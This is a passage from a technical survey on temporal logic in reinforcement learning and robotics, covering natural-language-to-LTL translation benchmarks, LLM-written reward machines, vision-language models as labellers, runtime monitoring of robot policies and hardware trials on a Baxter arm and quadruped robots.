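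Five experts wrote 36 deliberately difficult sentences to test nl2spec. With OpenAI's Codex as the language model, nl2spec translated 16 correctly at first (44%) and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections (86%). The researchers made these corrections themselves, with the intended formulas at hand, so the 86% figure applies to users who can recognise a wrong subformula. The five sentences that still failed included "Once a happened, b won't happen again".

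The fourth system, *NL2LTL* (Fuggitti and Chakraborti, 2023), is a software package that matches sentences to a list of standard patterns, which users can extend. Its web page, IBM's *From Natural Language to Linear-time Temporal Logic*, gives the example "Eventually send me a Slack after receiving a Gmail", which has the same kind of ambiguity as the lab instruction. It could mean $\mathsf{G}(\text{gmail} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{slack})$, which is true if no email ever arrives, or $\mathsf{F}(\text{gmail} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{slack})$, which is false in that case. NL2LTL translated only one of the 36 expert sentences correctly, because its patterns could not express most of the others.

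### Three ways to mark a translation

The strictest test compares the text of the model's formula with the text of the reference formula, so it rejects $\mathsf{F}\,\text{desk} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{coffee}$ if the reference lists the coffee first. Testing for logical equivalence is fairer, because it accepts any formula that is true of exactly the same runs as the reference. Tools such as Spot can check equivalence automatically.

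An apparent ambiguity can also disappear when the possible readings are equivalent. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence that needs a person to decide where the brackets go. The two options, $(a \,\mathsf{U}\, b) \vee \mathsf{G}\,a$ and $a \,\mathsf{U}\, (b \vee \mathsf{G}\,a)$, are both equivalent to $a \,\mathsf{W}\, b$, so the choice does not change the meaning.

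The third kind of test checks whether the formula gives the right verdict on example runs, or whether a controller built from it behaves correctly. This is closer to what the user cares about, but the result depends on which runs the tester picks. For example, a test with only the first two runs in the lab table can't distinguish strong until from weak until.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores the steps separately. It fills 43 sentence patterns with phrases from three scenarios: search and rescue, traffic lights and a warehouse. Each formula comes with one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. The table gives the percentage scores for the scenarios in that order.

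| System | Lifted sentences | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | 41.6 / 40.0 / 37.4 | 35.4 / 38.4 / 26.2 |
| nl2spec | 89.1 / 91.6 / 88.4 | 34.8 / 33.6 / 29.6 |
| NL2TL | 100 / 100 / 100 | 54.4 / 60.1 / 46.2 |

The large drop for nl2spec and NL2TL comes mainly from a step that English and colleagues call grounding, which here means matching a phrase to the scenario's name for the same thing. In the warehouse scenario, for example, the translator has to match "long chair" to "bench". GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, had the best result in that scenario. It matched 34% of the phrases correctly and got every phrase right in only 13% of sentences.

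NL2TL's score of 46.2% there for the whole process is therefore odd. The whole-process scores are almost identical to the paper's separate scores for giving the right verdict on both example runs, so they probably measure those verdicts rather than equivalence. A formula with a wrong name can pass such a test. For example, one warehouse sentence requires that, at every moment, the robot is delivering the long chair, waiting or looking for a glass. If the robot waits throughout the satisfying run, a formula that misnames the chair still gives the right verdict.

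None of these measures gives partial credit. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own scoring but say it is hard to define how far apart two formulas are.

### Current models and complicated formulas

The strongest recent evidence comes from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026). They generated 897 random formulas and added 578 rewritten versions with the same meanings. Fixed rules turned each formula into clumsy but exact English, which three language models each paraphrased. Bayat and colleagues tested five models on the resulting 5,900 sentences and on the VLTL-Bench patterns, with placeholders for the propositions. The scores are percentages of translations equivalent to the reference formula, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with a few.

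| Model | Random formulas | VLTL-Bench patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7 / 69.0 | 69.1 / 76.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8 / 66.8 | 73.8 / 73.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 / 59.4 | 71.4 / 73.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3 / 53.5 | 61.9 / 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5 / 46.7 | 66.7 / 69.1 |

Codex scored 44% in 2023 on sentences from the nl2spec experts. 36 of the VLTL-Bench patterns come from the same experts, so the last column gives a rough idea of progress since then. NL2TL scored 100% on VLTL-Bench, higher than any score in that column, although it uses a much older and smaller model. Its fine-tuning probably taught it the usual conventions for such sentences, while a general model has to guess which reading the writer of the reference formula intended.

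Success fell as formulas became more complex. Bayat and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each kind of complexity with the others held fixed. An automaton one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44, which would take a model from 67% correct to 47%. The factor was 0.65 for a longer formula and 0.77 for deeper nesting of temporal operators. The length of the English sentence had little effect (0.91), which was statistically significant for only one of the five models. Large automata already slow down some training methods, and tasks that involve them are also harder to translate.

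These averages are weak evidence of how well the models translate simple instructions. The coffee formula has nine symbols and two levels of temporal operators, whereas the random formulas have up to 80 symbols and nine levels. Few people would give a robot such a complicated instruction. Some of the errors came from the test itself. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and eventually rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

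Unfamiliar subject matter lowers scores further. When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions that a simulated vehicle could visit, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.4%. They attribute the drop to the model also having to match phrases to regions and interpret actions. Some of the drop may also come from changes in wording, because GPT-5.4-mini had rewritten the sentences as robot instructions.

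*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower scores on engineering requirements, where each sentence comes with a description of the propositions a translator may use. GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and 14.7% with five. The examples raised its share of valid formulas from 67% to 78%, so they mostly helped with the format. Its main error was using proposition names that didn't match the description or inventing new ones. The paper's own system scored 27.8%. Lang2LTL scored 2.1% because it produced simple sequences of goals where the requirements had nested conditions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

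Tests on real documents are small, partly because someone has to translate each sentence by hand as a reference. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares six models on 15 requirements, so one error changes a model's score by almost seven percentage points.

### Forcing valid syntax

A language model can produce an invalid formula, for example by leaving a bracket open. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking any next word or symbol that would break the grammar. It helped Lang2LTL's T5 model considerably on unfamiliar types of formula. But in *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025), the language model Gemma 3 translated more accurately when the grammar was only in its prompt than when constrained decoding also enforced it, possibly because blocking the model's most likely next symbol can lead it to produce a valid formula with a different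 meaning.

Schön and colleagues use a classifier as the translator instead of generating text. It has 421 million parameters, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In one version, it picks answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which one, and a program fills in the matching pattern. In the other, it builds the formula from the outside in. For the lab instruction, it would first choose $\mathsf{U}$, then $\neg$ and "mail" for the two sides, and finally "lab" under the negation. If the designer includes $\mathsf{W}$ among the options, the first choice alone decides between the two meanings of "until".

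On three benchmarks, this approach matched or beat the best language models that can run locally, and used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. It needs training for each kind of task, and the first version can only produce combinations of patterns from the designer's list.

Valid syntax doesn't guarantee the right meaning. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives a sample translation of "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room":

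$$\mathsf{F}(\text{red\_room} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{green\_room}).$$

If the two propositions describe the robot's location, the robot can satisfy this formula without touching the box. No grammar can fix this, because the formula has no proposition for the box's position.

### Limiting the error rate

Other researchers try to control how often a translation is wrong. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) splits translation into a series of questions for a language model and uses conformal prediction to decide when an answer is too uncertain. Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to choose a cut-off score, so that the answers scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When the main model is too uncertain, the program queries a second model and, if necessary, asks the user.

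*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out that a guarantee on how often a set of candidate formulas contains the right one doesn't limit the risk that an accepted translation is wrong. Suppose a system produces a set for each of 1,000 instructions, and 950 of the sets contain the right formula. In 500 cases the set has only one formula, and the system carries it out without asking. All 50 sets that lack the right formula could be among these 500, so up to 10% of the formulas it carries out without asking could be wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* therefore aims to control the error rate among accepted translations.

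Such guarantees also require the test examples to resemble the instructions people will give. If everyone who wrote the examples meant strong until, the system may produce the wrong formula with high confidence when a user means weak until.

### What a correct formula leaves open

With a good translator, the user doesn't have to write the formula but still has to confirm that it is right. Bayat and colleagues' program uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and asks the user to approve it. This catches many errors, but not the one in the lab example. The rule for strong until produces "... holds until ... holds", which a user who meant weak until would probably approve. A better check would be to show the user a run on which the two formulas differ and ask, "The mail never comes and the robot stays outside. Is that acceptable?"

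In Bayat and colleagues' simulation, the software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle. Each controller worked from at least some starting positions and satisfied its formula. But the software already had a model of the vehicle and a labelling function for the coloured regions.

Lang2LTL also needs someone to supply the labels. Each entry in its landmark database has a description, which the language model uses, and a function that determines from the robot's state whether the proposition is true. For a shop, this function can check the distance to a point on the map, as ZoneEnv's simulator does. The tests in 21 cities only compared formulas, so they never ran these functions.

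The mail instruction has no such ready-made check. A translator can put the word "mail" in the right place in the formula, but someone still has to decide whether one letter counts, whether a parcel at reception has arrived, and which sensor would detect the mail. Better translation would let more people give instructions to temporal-logic agents, but the difficulty of translation does little to explain why researchers test in gridworlds, since they can write the formulas themselves.

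## Foundation models as authors of reward machines and sources of labels

Code is needed to decide when "mail" is true, and language models can write both code and formulas. *ARM-FM* has a language model write the whole specification: the automaton, the rewards and the labelling function. Instead of using code to assign labels, other researchers show camera images to a vision-language model, a large pretrained model that can answer questions about pictures. Such a model could replace the simulator as the source of labels.

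### A specification written by GPT-4o

The designer supplies a description of the mission and an image of the environment. In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of gridworlds, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The method has four steps:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a reward machine as plain text.
2. Another model, the critic, looks for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the generator revises its draft. A person can take the critic's place in any round.
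3. The generator writes a Python function for each event, and the critic reviews these too.
4. The generator describes each automaton state in words, such as "pick up a blue key", and a program turns the description into an embedding.

For DoorKey, GPT-4o produced this machine after three rounds:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | has the key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | a door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
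| $u_1$ | no longer has the key | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
| $u_2$ | at the goal | $u_3$ | 1.0 |

The policy receives the observation and the embedding of the current description. Since "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, the agent can apply what it learned from one to the other. In one test, an agent trained on two tasks completed a new task made of familiar subgoals without further training. But the embedding covers only the current stage. If two new tasks both begin with a blue key, the policy can't tell them apart until it has the key, so it is myopic in the same way as GenZ-LTL.

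### Results in four environments

Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Environment | Agents without the full method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | DQN; DQN with a curiosity bonus; a language model that chooses the actions | higher reward on DoorKey at every grid size; near-perfect reward on three harder tasks, where the others made no progress |
| Craftium, mining a diamond | PPO with a reward only for the diamond | completes the whole sequence consistently; PPO alone makes minimal progress |
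| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks | a standard algorithm with a reward only for success | higher success rates in most tasks |
| XLand-MiniGrid, up to ten tasks at once | no machine; only its rewards; only its embeddings | only the full method keeps a high success rate with ten tasks |

Most of these comparisons confirm that rewards for intermediate stages help, as earlier experiments with handwritten reward machines found. None of the agents compared had a handwritten machine, so the results don't show whether one written by an expert would have worked better.

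People also had to correct some of the machines. One MiniGrid machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, the original rewards led the arm to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled them.

The rescaled version still has a weakness. *ARM-FM* includes a proof sketch that the extra rewards preserve the optimal policy if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward. In the Meta-World machine in the paper's appendix, approaching the object adds 0.2, grasping it adds 0.4, and losing the grip subtracts 0.4 and leads back to the first state, so each round gains 0.2. Before discounting, fifteen rounds are worth 3.0, more than the 2.9 reward for finishing the task. The arm learned most of the tasks better than the comparison agent, so it evidently didn't get stuck in this loop, but the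 critic and the person had both missed the problem.

The Craftium machine, which nobody corrected, contains a different mistake. Its rewards for stone, iron and diamond are assigned to transitions that the machine doesn't have, so a program that followed the text literally would give a reward only for wood. This may be a printing error, since the agent did learn the whole sequence.

### How often the machines are right

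*ARM-FM* tested the writing separately from the training by having several open models write reward machines and labelling code for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. However, the judge was Qwen3-30B, a language model from the same family as Qwen3-32B. No human corrected any of the 1,000 machines, and the multi-task training used at most ten of the tasks.

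*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but stricter test. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, wrote ten reward machines for each of 12 tasks, and a program checked whether each machine accepted the same label sequences as an expert's, up to length 15. All 120 machines passed when Gemma was given the expert's propositions. When it also had to invent the propositions, 114 passed and the other six were malformed.

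These figures depend heavily on the prompt, which asks for a separate machine for each independent subgoal. A program then combines the machines. When Gemma had to write a single machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 were right. It failed every time on three robot-arm tasks whose subgoals can be done in several orders. This is the any-order problem again, and a program can list the necessary states more reliably than a language model.

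Language models can also play a smaller part in writing automata. According to the comparison in *ARM-FM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) use one to answer queries from a classical automaton-learning algorithm, which also needs expert demonstrations. Alsadat and colleagues (2025) use text from a language model as feedback for a solver that searches for the automaton.

### Where the generated code gets its information

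The *ARM-FM* appendix prints the labelling functions for MiniGrid. The one for the key is a single line:

```
return env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"
```

Here `env` is the simulator, and `env.carrying` is its record of what the agent holds. The function for "a door is open" checks every grid cell, so it returns true for an open door even if the agent can't see it. The function for the goal looks up the agent's exact coordinates. The prompt lists these variables and restricts the model to them.

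All of this is privileged state. GPT-4o now writes the labelling function instead of a programmer, but the labels still come from the simulator. The appendix doesn't include the labelling code for Craftium or Meta-World. In Meta-World, even the agent's observation contains the exact positions of the gripper and the objects. *ARM-FM* mentions that a labelling function could query another foundation model instead, but its experiments use code.

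Automatic coding still removes one practical obstacle. Krug and Neider blamed the slow spread of reward machines partly on the work of writing a labelling function for each standard environment. A language model can now do much of that work for any simulator whose internal variables it can access. A physical robot has no `env.carrying` variable, so someone would have to build a system that infers its value from a camera or a pressure sensor.

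### Labels from a vision-language model

Parac, Ardon and colleagues get labels by showing recorded frames to Gemma 4 and asking about one proposition at a time, for example "Is the drawer open?" They tested this in an 8 by 8 grid with coloured shapes, a simulated robot-arm scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, and a three-dimensional room where the agent picks up boxes and balls. For some of the propositions, the table gives the percentages for precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a yes).

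| Proposition | Frames where it is true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: on a red object | 5.5 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 98.9 |
| Grid: on a circle | 4.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 98.7 |
| Arm: drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Arm: cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| Arm: drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 |
| Arm: window fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 |
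| Room: just picked up a box | 1.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 96.4 |

Gemma's answers about the window are nearly useless. They are right 59.0% of the time, while always answering "no" would be right 63.9% of the time. The precision and recall imply that Gemma answers "yes" on about 40% of frames where the window is fully open and on about 30% of frames where it isn't.

The best results in the arm scene come from propositions that are easy to see. A locked drawer has a red handle, so the handle's colour shows whether the drawer is unlocked. The prompt includes the rule that a cube that isn't visible must be in the drawer. The simulator also draws the robot arm as transparent, so the arm never hides the objects. None of these aids would be available with a camera in a real kitchen.

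Averaging over many frames can remove random errors but not systematic ones. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained a small network on Gemma's labels for each environment. In the grid, the network's accuracy rose to 100.0%, above Gemma's own. For the window it stayed at 58.3%, so Gemma probably misjudges the same kinds of image repeatedly. The grid result was also easier to achieve than it looks, because with ten fixed layouts and 64 cells the network had at most 640 different pictures to learn.

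There is less evidence on whether the answers are consistent over time. In the arm scene, Gemma saw only every tenth frame and a program filled in the labels between them, so any flickering from one frame to the next would be hidden. Parac, Ardon and colleagues cite earlier evidence that vision-language models give an image a higher progress score when it appears later in a sequence, which is one reason to ask about single images. For pickups they needed the sequence, because a single image can't show that a box has just disappeared. They gave Gemma the whole episode, asked in which frame each object vanished, and matched the answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames.

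*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) used recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset. Its monitor, which compares embeddings, recognised the phases of a manipulation task substantially more reliably than Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. In *ARM-FM*, rewards from CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021, led to no progress in MiniGrid. Gemma 4 handles a similar grid almost perfectly, but its task was easier because it answered questions about single events, with example images, whereas CLIP had to score how well an image matched the entire goal. Neither *ARM-FM* nor Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the largest proprietary models of 2026 as labellers.

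### Learning from imperfect answers

A poor labeller can still support a good policy if the program knows how poor it is. Parac, Ardon and colleagues start from independent belief updating and add two kinds of knowledge. If $\tilde L$ is the label that Gemma reports, the weight of a move from $u$ to $u'$ is

$$C[u,u',\tilde L] = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[\delta(u,L)=u'\bigr]\;P(\tilde L \mid L).$$

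The last factor contains Gemma's error rates for each proposition. The first factor specifies which labels are plausible in each machine state. In the grid, for example, every object has a colour and a shape. Suppose the labeller detects 90% of true propositions and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. If it reports "red" but no shape, the probability that the agent is still looking for a red object stays at 94%. If it reports "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has found a red object is 84%.

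The next table gives success rates in the arm scene, averaged over five training runs. The agents learned from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. In the first column of results, Gemma judged whether the whole task was complete, and there was no reward machine.

| Task | Gemma judges whole task | Labels taken at face value | Independent updating | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
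| Open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The full belief matched the true labels on three of the four tasks, even though two of these involve the window. One likely reason is that its machines include states for "unlocked", which Gemma recognises well, and a window can't open until it is unlocked. The machines in the two columns to its left lacked these states, so the gain comes partly from a better machine. Changing the learning algorithm while keeping the same labels also raised success on "close and lock" from 0.53 to 0.92, but made results on the cube tasks worse.

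The reward machine also provides memory that a vision-language model lacks when it looks at single images. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested how well Gemma could order frames from the task "reach a triangle, then a circle" by progress. It scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect. When the simulator painted visited objects yellow, the score rose to 0.88. When the program used Gemma's own labels to split the run at the triangle and scored each half separately, the score reached 0.99.

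This method still uses a simulator. Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimated Gemma's error rates by comparing its answers with true labels, and used the simulator's success check to pick the best version of each policy. They also trained the policies with propositions and reward machines written by experts, so the experiments did not test the whole process from an English instruction to a policy. Outside a simulator, a person could estimate the error rates by labelling a sample of frames, which is much less work than labelling them all.

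### The cost of asking

In the arm scene from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, Gemma took about 70 hours on one graphics processor to label about 100,000 frames for five propositions, or about half a second per answer. At that rate, labelling ten million frames on one processor would take about 58 days with one question per frame and about 290 days with five. A hundred processors would answer all five questions in about three days.

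Two things make the method practical. An agent that learns from recordings needs each frame labelled only once, and the labels can be reused for every task with the same propositions. The 70 hours of labelling covered all four arm tasks, whose 20 training runs took about 80 hours in total. For agents that explore, the small network trained on Gemma's answers does the labelling. In the grid, such an agent took ten million steps in about three hours of computing and did as well as one whose network had learned from true labels. But the small network is reliable only on scenes like those in its training data, so a robot that moves to a new building would need new answers from the large model.

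So researchers no longer need simulator labels to avoid query costs, at least where recordings cover the scenes the agent will meet. Accuracy is a more serious limit, and it depends on the proposition.

### Temporal logic as a test for robot policies

In some of the most realistic simulators where researchers have applied temporal logic, they use it to evaluate policies trained without it. These policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Researchers usually score them by the fraction of attempts that succeed, which ignores what happens during each attempt.

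Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, check such policies against ten formula templates on finite traces. One requires the robot to hold any object it has grasped in a stable grip until it releases it:

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(\text{grasped} \to (\text{stable grasp} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{released})\bigr).$$

Another formula forbids touching clean objects after raw food until the robot has sanitised its gripper. A program runs each formula's automaton during the attempt. An ordinary automaton stays in its rejecting state after the first violation, so it can't count later ones. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition that resets it. They also divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied. Without this division, five unstable grasps in ten attempts would score the same as five in a hundred, and a robot that never picked anything up would score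 as perfectly safe.

In tests of seven robot models on 50 kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates weren't always safer, and successful runs still contained violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies signal temporal logic to finished runs and reports the fraction that succeed but break a safety rule.

In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) give detailed examples of what a success rate can miss. One policy put two mugs on two plates in 47 of 50 attempts. When they repeated the 47 successful runs and let the policy continue for one more second, the goal remained true throughout that second in only 16. In one run, a mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again.

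The same task also produced false failures. The benchmark requires each mug's centre to be less than 30 millimetres from its plate's centre. Another policy missed this limit by less than 4 millimetres five times, and each attempt was labelled a failure even though both mugs were resting on their plates. The simulator's positions were exact, so the labels were correct under the 30-millimetre rule, but the rule was a poor definition of "on the plate".

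In a stove task, the number of violations depended heavily on the formula. When the rule limited contact force to 140 newtons, 42 of one policy's 49 successful runs and 47 of another's 50 broke it, always while a finger pressed the stove button. Many of these violations were brief rises in force. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then wrote a rule that allows up to 280 newtons if the force drops below 140 again within half a second, and only 15 and 12 runs broke it.

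### Evaluation compared with training

Evaluation avoids most of the difficulties that temporal logic causes in training. The policy already exists, so it doesn't have to find a sparse reward or explore every automaton state. A wrong label gives a wrong score for one run, but it doesn't train the policy to exploit labelling errors. That risk returns if developers use the scores to choose or retrain their policies.

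Privileged state is also less of a drawback here, because the test already takes place in a simulator. It makes monitoring fast. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that reading the simulator's state and evaluating the formulas took about 4 milliseconds per step, less than a hundredth of the time Gemma took to produce one answer. The policy doesn't receive the privileged state and can work from camera images alone.

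Other researchers do give formulas to vision-language-action models as part of the task. *Logic-VLA* (2026) adds requirements in signal temporal logic to a drone policy's instructions. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives a robot policy the formula as a graph of the goals and their order. The policy still has to find the relevant objects in its images, but the benchmark defines what each goal means. Unlike most agents in LetterWorld or ZoneEnv, these models build on policies that already control a robot, so the formula doesn't have to guide learning that starts from random movements.

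Moving the monitors to physical robots would bring back the labelling problem. Mensah and Kress-Gazit note that their tool receives one complete observation per action at fixed intervals, whereas a robot's sensors produce readings at different times and with different delays. A monitor would also have to allow for perception errors. Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave both problems to future work.

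## Demonstrations on real robots

Some teams have tested temporal-logic methods on physical robots. They had no simulator to supply the labels, so they had to choose propositions their sensors could detect. The trials differ in how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

### Toast on a Baxter robot

In the oldest of these trials, the robot did all its learning on the hardware. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, taught a Baxter, a two-armed robot, to put a piece of bread into a toaster. The arm had to carry the bread to the slot and let go at the right moment. The formula has five propositions:

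$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{table} \vee \text{toaster}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,\text{slot} \;\wedge\; (\text{closed} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{slot}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\text{slot} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{open})$$

The gripper must never enter the space of the table or the toaster. It must reach the slot, staying closed until then and open afterwards. "Table", "toaster" and "slot" are each true when the gripper is inside the corresponding box-shaped region of space. "Closed" and "open" depend on how the width of the gripper's opening compares with a threshold. Joint encoders measured the arm's angles, and motion-tracking cameras followed the gripper.

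Li and colleagues deliberately did not track the bread, so none of the five propositions refers to it. The system therefore did not need object recognition, but an empty gripper that opened at the slot would also satisfy the formula.

The reward was the robustness score of the whole attempt. Training took 80 rounds of ten attempts, each lasting about six seconds, or 80 minutes of movement in total. Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training, so the arm could make mistakes without breaking anything, and penalised the gripper for entering the space where the toaster had stood. The label depends only on coordinates, so it works whether or not the toaster is there.

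The policy is simple enough to learn from so few attempts. It has separate settings for each of the 100 time steps in an attempt, so the arm can learn to open its gripper at a particular step without an automaton to track its progress. But the policy's 21 input numbers describe only the robot, so it could not detect that someone had moved the toaster.

This trial compared the policy trained on the formula with one trained on a hand-written reward, using the same robot. The hand-written reward combined the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and a term for keeping the gripper closed until it came within 3 centimetres of the slot's centre. In ten attempts with each policy, the formula-trained one succeeded every time, while the other failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

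Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a wide range of success rates, since a policy that works 74% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The failure of the hand-written reward is also hard to interpret, because other values for its three weights might have worked. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand because a thorough search on the robot would have taken too long. They present this dependence on weights as a reason to prefer the formula, but they had to make some manual adjustments to the robustness score too, rescaling the gripper's opening to match the distances. In their simulated tests, a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula when an arm had to reach one goal, but clearly worse when it had to reach three goals in order.

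The paper's written-out score also contains an error. For the first part of the formula, the score should be the smaller of the safety margins for the table and the toaster, according to the definition, but the printed version takes the larger. An arm trained on the printed version could hit the table without penalty as long as it stayed out of the toaster's space. The error probably affects only the text, since a program can generate the score from the formula.

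In the group's 2017 follow-up, Li and colleagues smoothed the robustness score so that gradient-based methods could use it, but they returned to simulated navigation. A later project applied formal specifications to a cooking task.

### Gaits as sequences of footfalls

A trotting animal moves diagonally opposite legs together. A program that rewards a robot for trotting needs memory, because when all four feet are on the ground, the pair to lift next depends on which pair was last in the air. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) supplies this memory with a reward machine over four propositions, each stating whether a particular foot is on the ground.

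The machine for trotting has two states. It moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$ when only the front-left and back-right feet touch the ground, and back to $q_0$ when only the other two do. The robot gets an ordinary walking reward, mainly for keeping to the commanded speed without wasting energy, and the program multiplies this reward by 1,000 whenever the machine changes state. This alone would encourage the robot to rush through the poses, so the machine cannot change state until a minimum number of steps has passed. An operator can change that number to make the gait faster or slower.

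DeFazio and colleagues wrote machines for six gaits, none with more than five states. Two of the gaits, which they call Three-One and Half-Bound, were new to the literature as far as they knew. In simulation on flat ground, trotting used less than half as much energy per metre as bounding, in which the two front feet move together, as do the two back feet.

The policies were trained entirely in a simulator, where 4,096 copies of the robot ran in parallel. Most policies trained for 100 million steps, which at 50 steps per second would have taken a single physical robot 23 days of continuous walking for each gait. To prepare the policies for real conditions, the simulator varied the ground friction, pushed the robot and added noise to its observations.

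DeFazio and colleagues then ran all six policies, without further training, on a Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Force sensors in its feet supplied the labels. An operator steered the robot with a joystick along an outdoor concrete walkway and changed the gait frequency as it walked. All six gaits worked, and the feet touched down in the intended order. The paper doesn't report how many attempts they made or how often the robot fell, and they ran no other policy on the same path for comparison.

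An earlier version of the work, DeFazio and Zhang's *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (2021), had no hardware trial. It trained three gaits in a different simulator and counted a foot as lifted when the foot was at least 5 centimetres above the ground. The simulator provides that height exactly, but the A1 has to estimate it. Contact is easier to detect on the robot because its feet measure force.

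The comparisons in the 2024 paper come from simulation. Every agent received the same reward from the reward machine, but only one could see the machine's current state. That agent learned faster in all six gaits, with the largest advantage in the more complicated ones. Giving another agent the last 12 steps of observations instead did not help. This may be partly because the history was too short, since at the slowest setting at least 12 steps pass between one pose and the next. These results support using the automaton as a form of memory, but they don't compare the reward machine with other ways of rewarding a gait.

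The reward machine gave DeFazio and colleagues a short description of the gait that is easy to change. The logic was not the reason the robot could walk outdoors. They built on an existing simulator setup for legged robots, and other researchers had already transferred learned gaits to hardware by other means, such as imitating recorded movements or specifying when each leg should swing.

Wrong labels also do less damage here than in the coffee task, where one false positive can spoil a run. If a force sensor wrongly reports a pose, the machine moves on too early and the robot skips part of a stride. But a gait repeats, so the machine's state can match the feet again within a stride or two.

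### New gait specifications, still in simulation

The more recent *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) specifies gaits in greater detail, but its method has not been run on a physical robot. It uses signal temporal logic to describe three gaits for a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. The robot should walk at up to 0.7 metres per second, trot at up to 1.7 and bound above that. Over a window of 30 steps, the formulas limit quantities such as the torque in each joint, the tilt of the body and the fraction of time that certain feet are on the ground.

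The study has better comparisons with policies trained without logic than the hardware trials do. The researchers ran every policy 20 times at each of nine speeds and counted a run as successful if the average speed was within 15% of the commanded speed. The policy trained on their formulas succeeded every time up to 2.0 metres per second and 70% of the time at 2.1. The policy trained on the standard hand-written reward for this robot succeeded every time up to 1.9 and never above that. The policy trained on a reward that GPT-5.5 wrote directly as code succeeded every time up to 1.6 and fell at higher speeds.

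Only the policy trained on the researchers' formulas used the expected gait at every speed, as judged from videos. The comparison favoured that policy, because the standard reward does not specify three different gaits. The numerical limits in the formulas also came from recordings of three specialist policies, information that the hand-written reward lacked. When GPT-5.5 wrote the formulas instead, with limits fitted to the same recordings, the policy never succeeded at the three highest speeds.

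Some results suggest that moving to hardware would be difficult. On terrain not seen in training, the policy completed 17 of 20 runs down a 5-degree slope but only 9 of 20 up one, and 4 of 20 up shallow stairs. Gait changes were also unreliable. With a 10-step window, the robot usually switched from a trot to a bound but almost never back again, and with a 20-step window the opposite was true. Atasever and colleagues name validation beyond simulation as a next step.

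### Fetching a book and a bottle of juice

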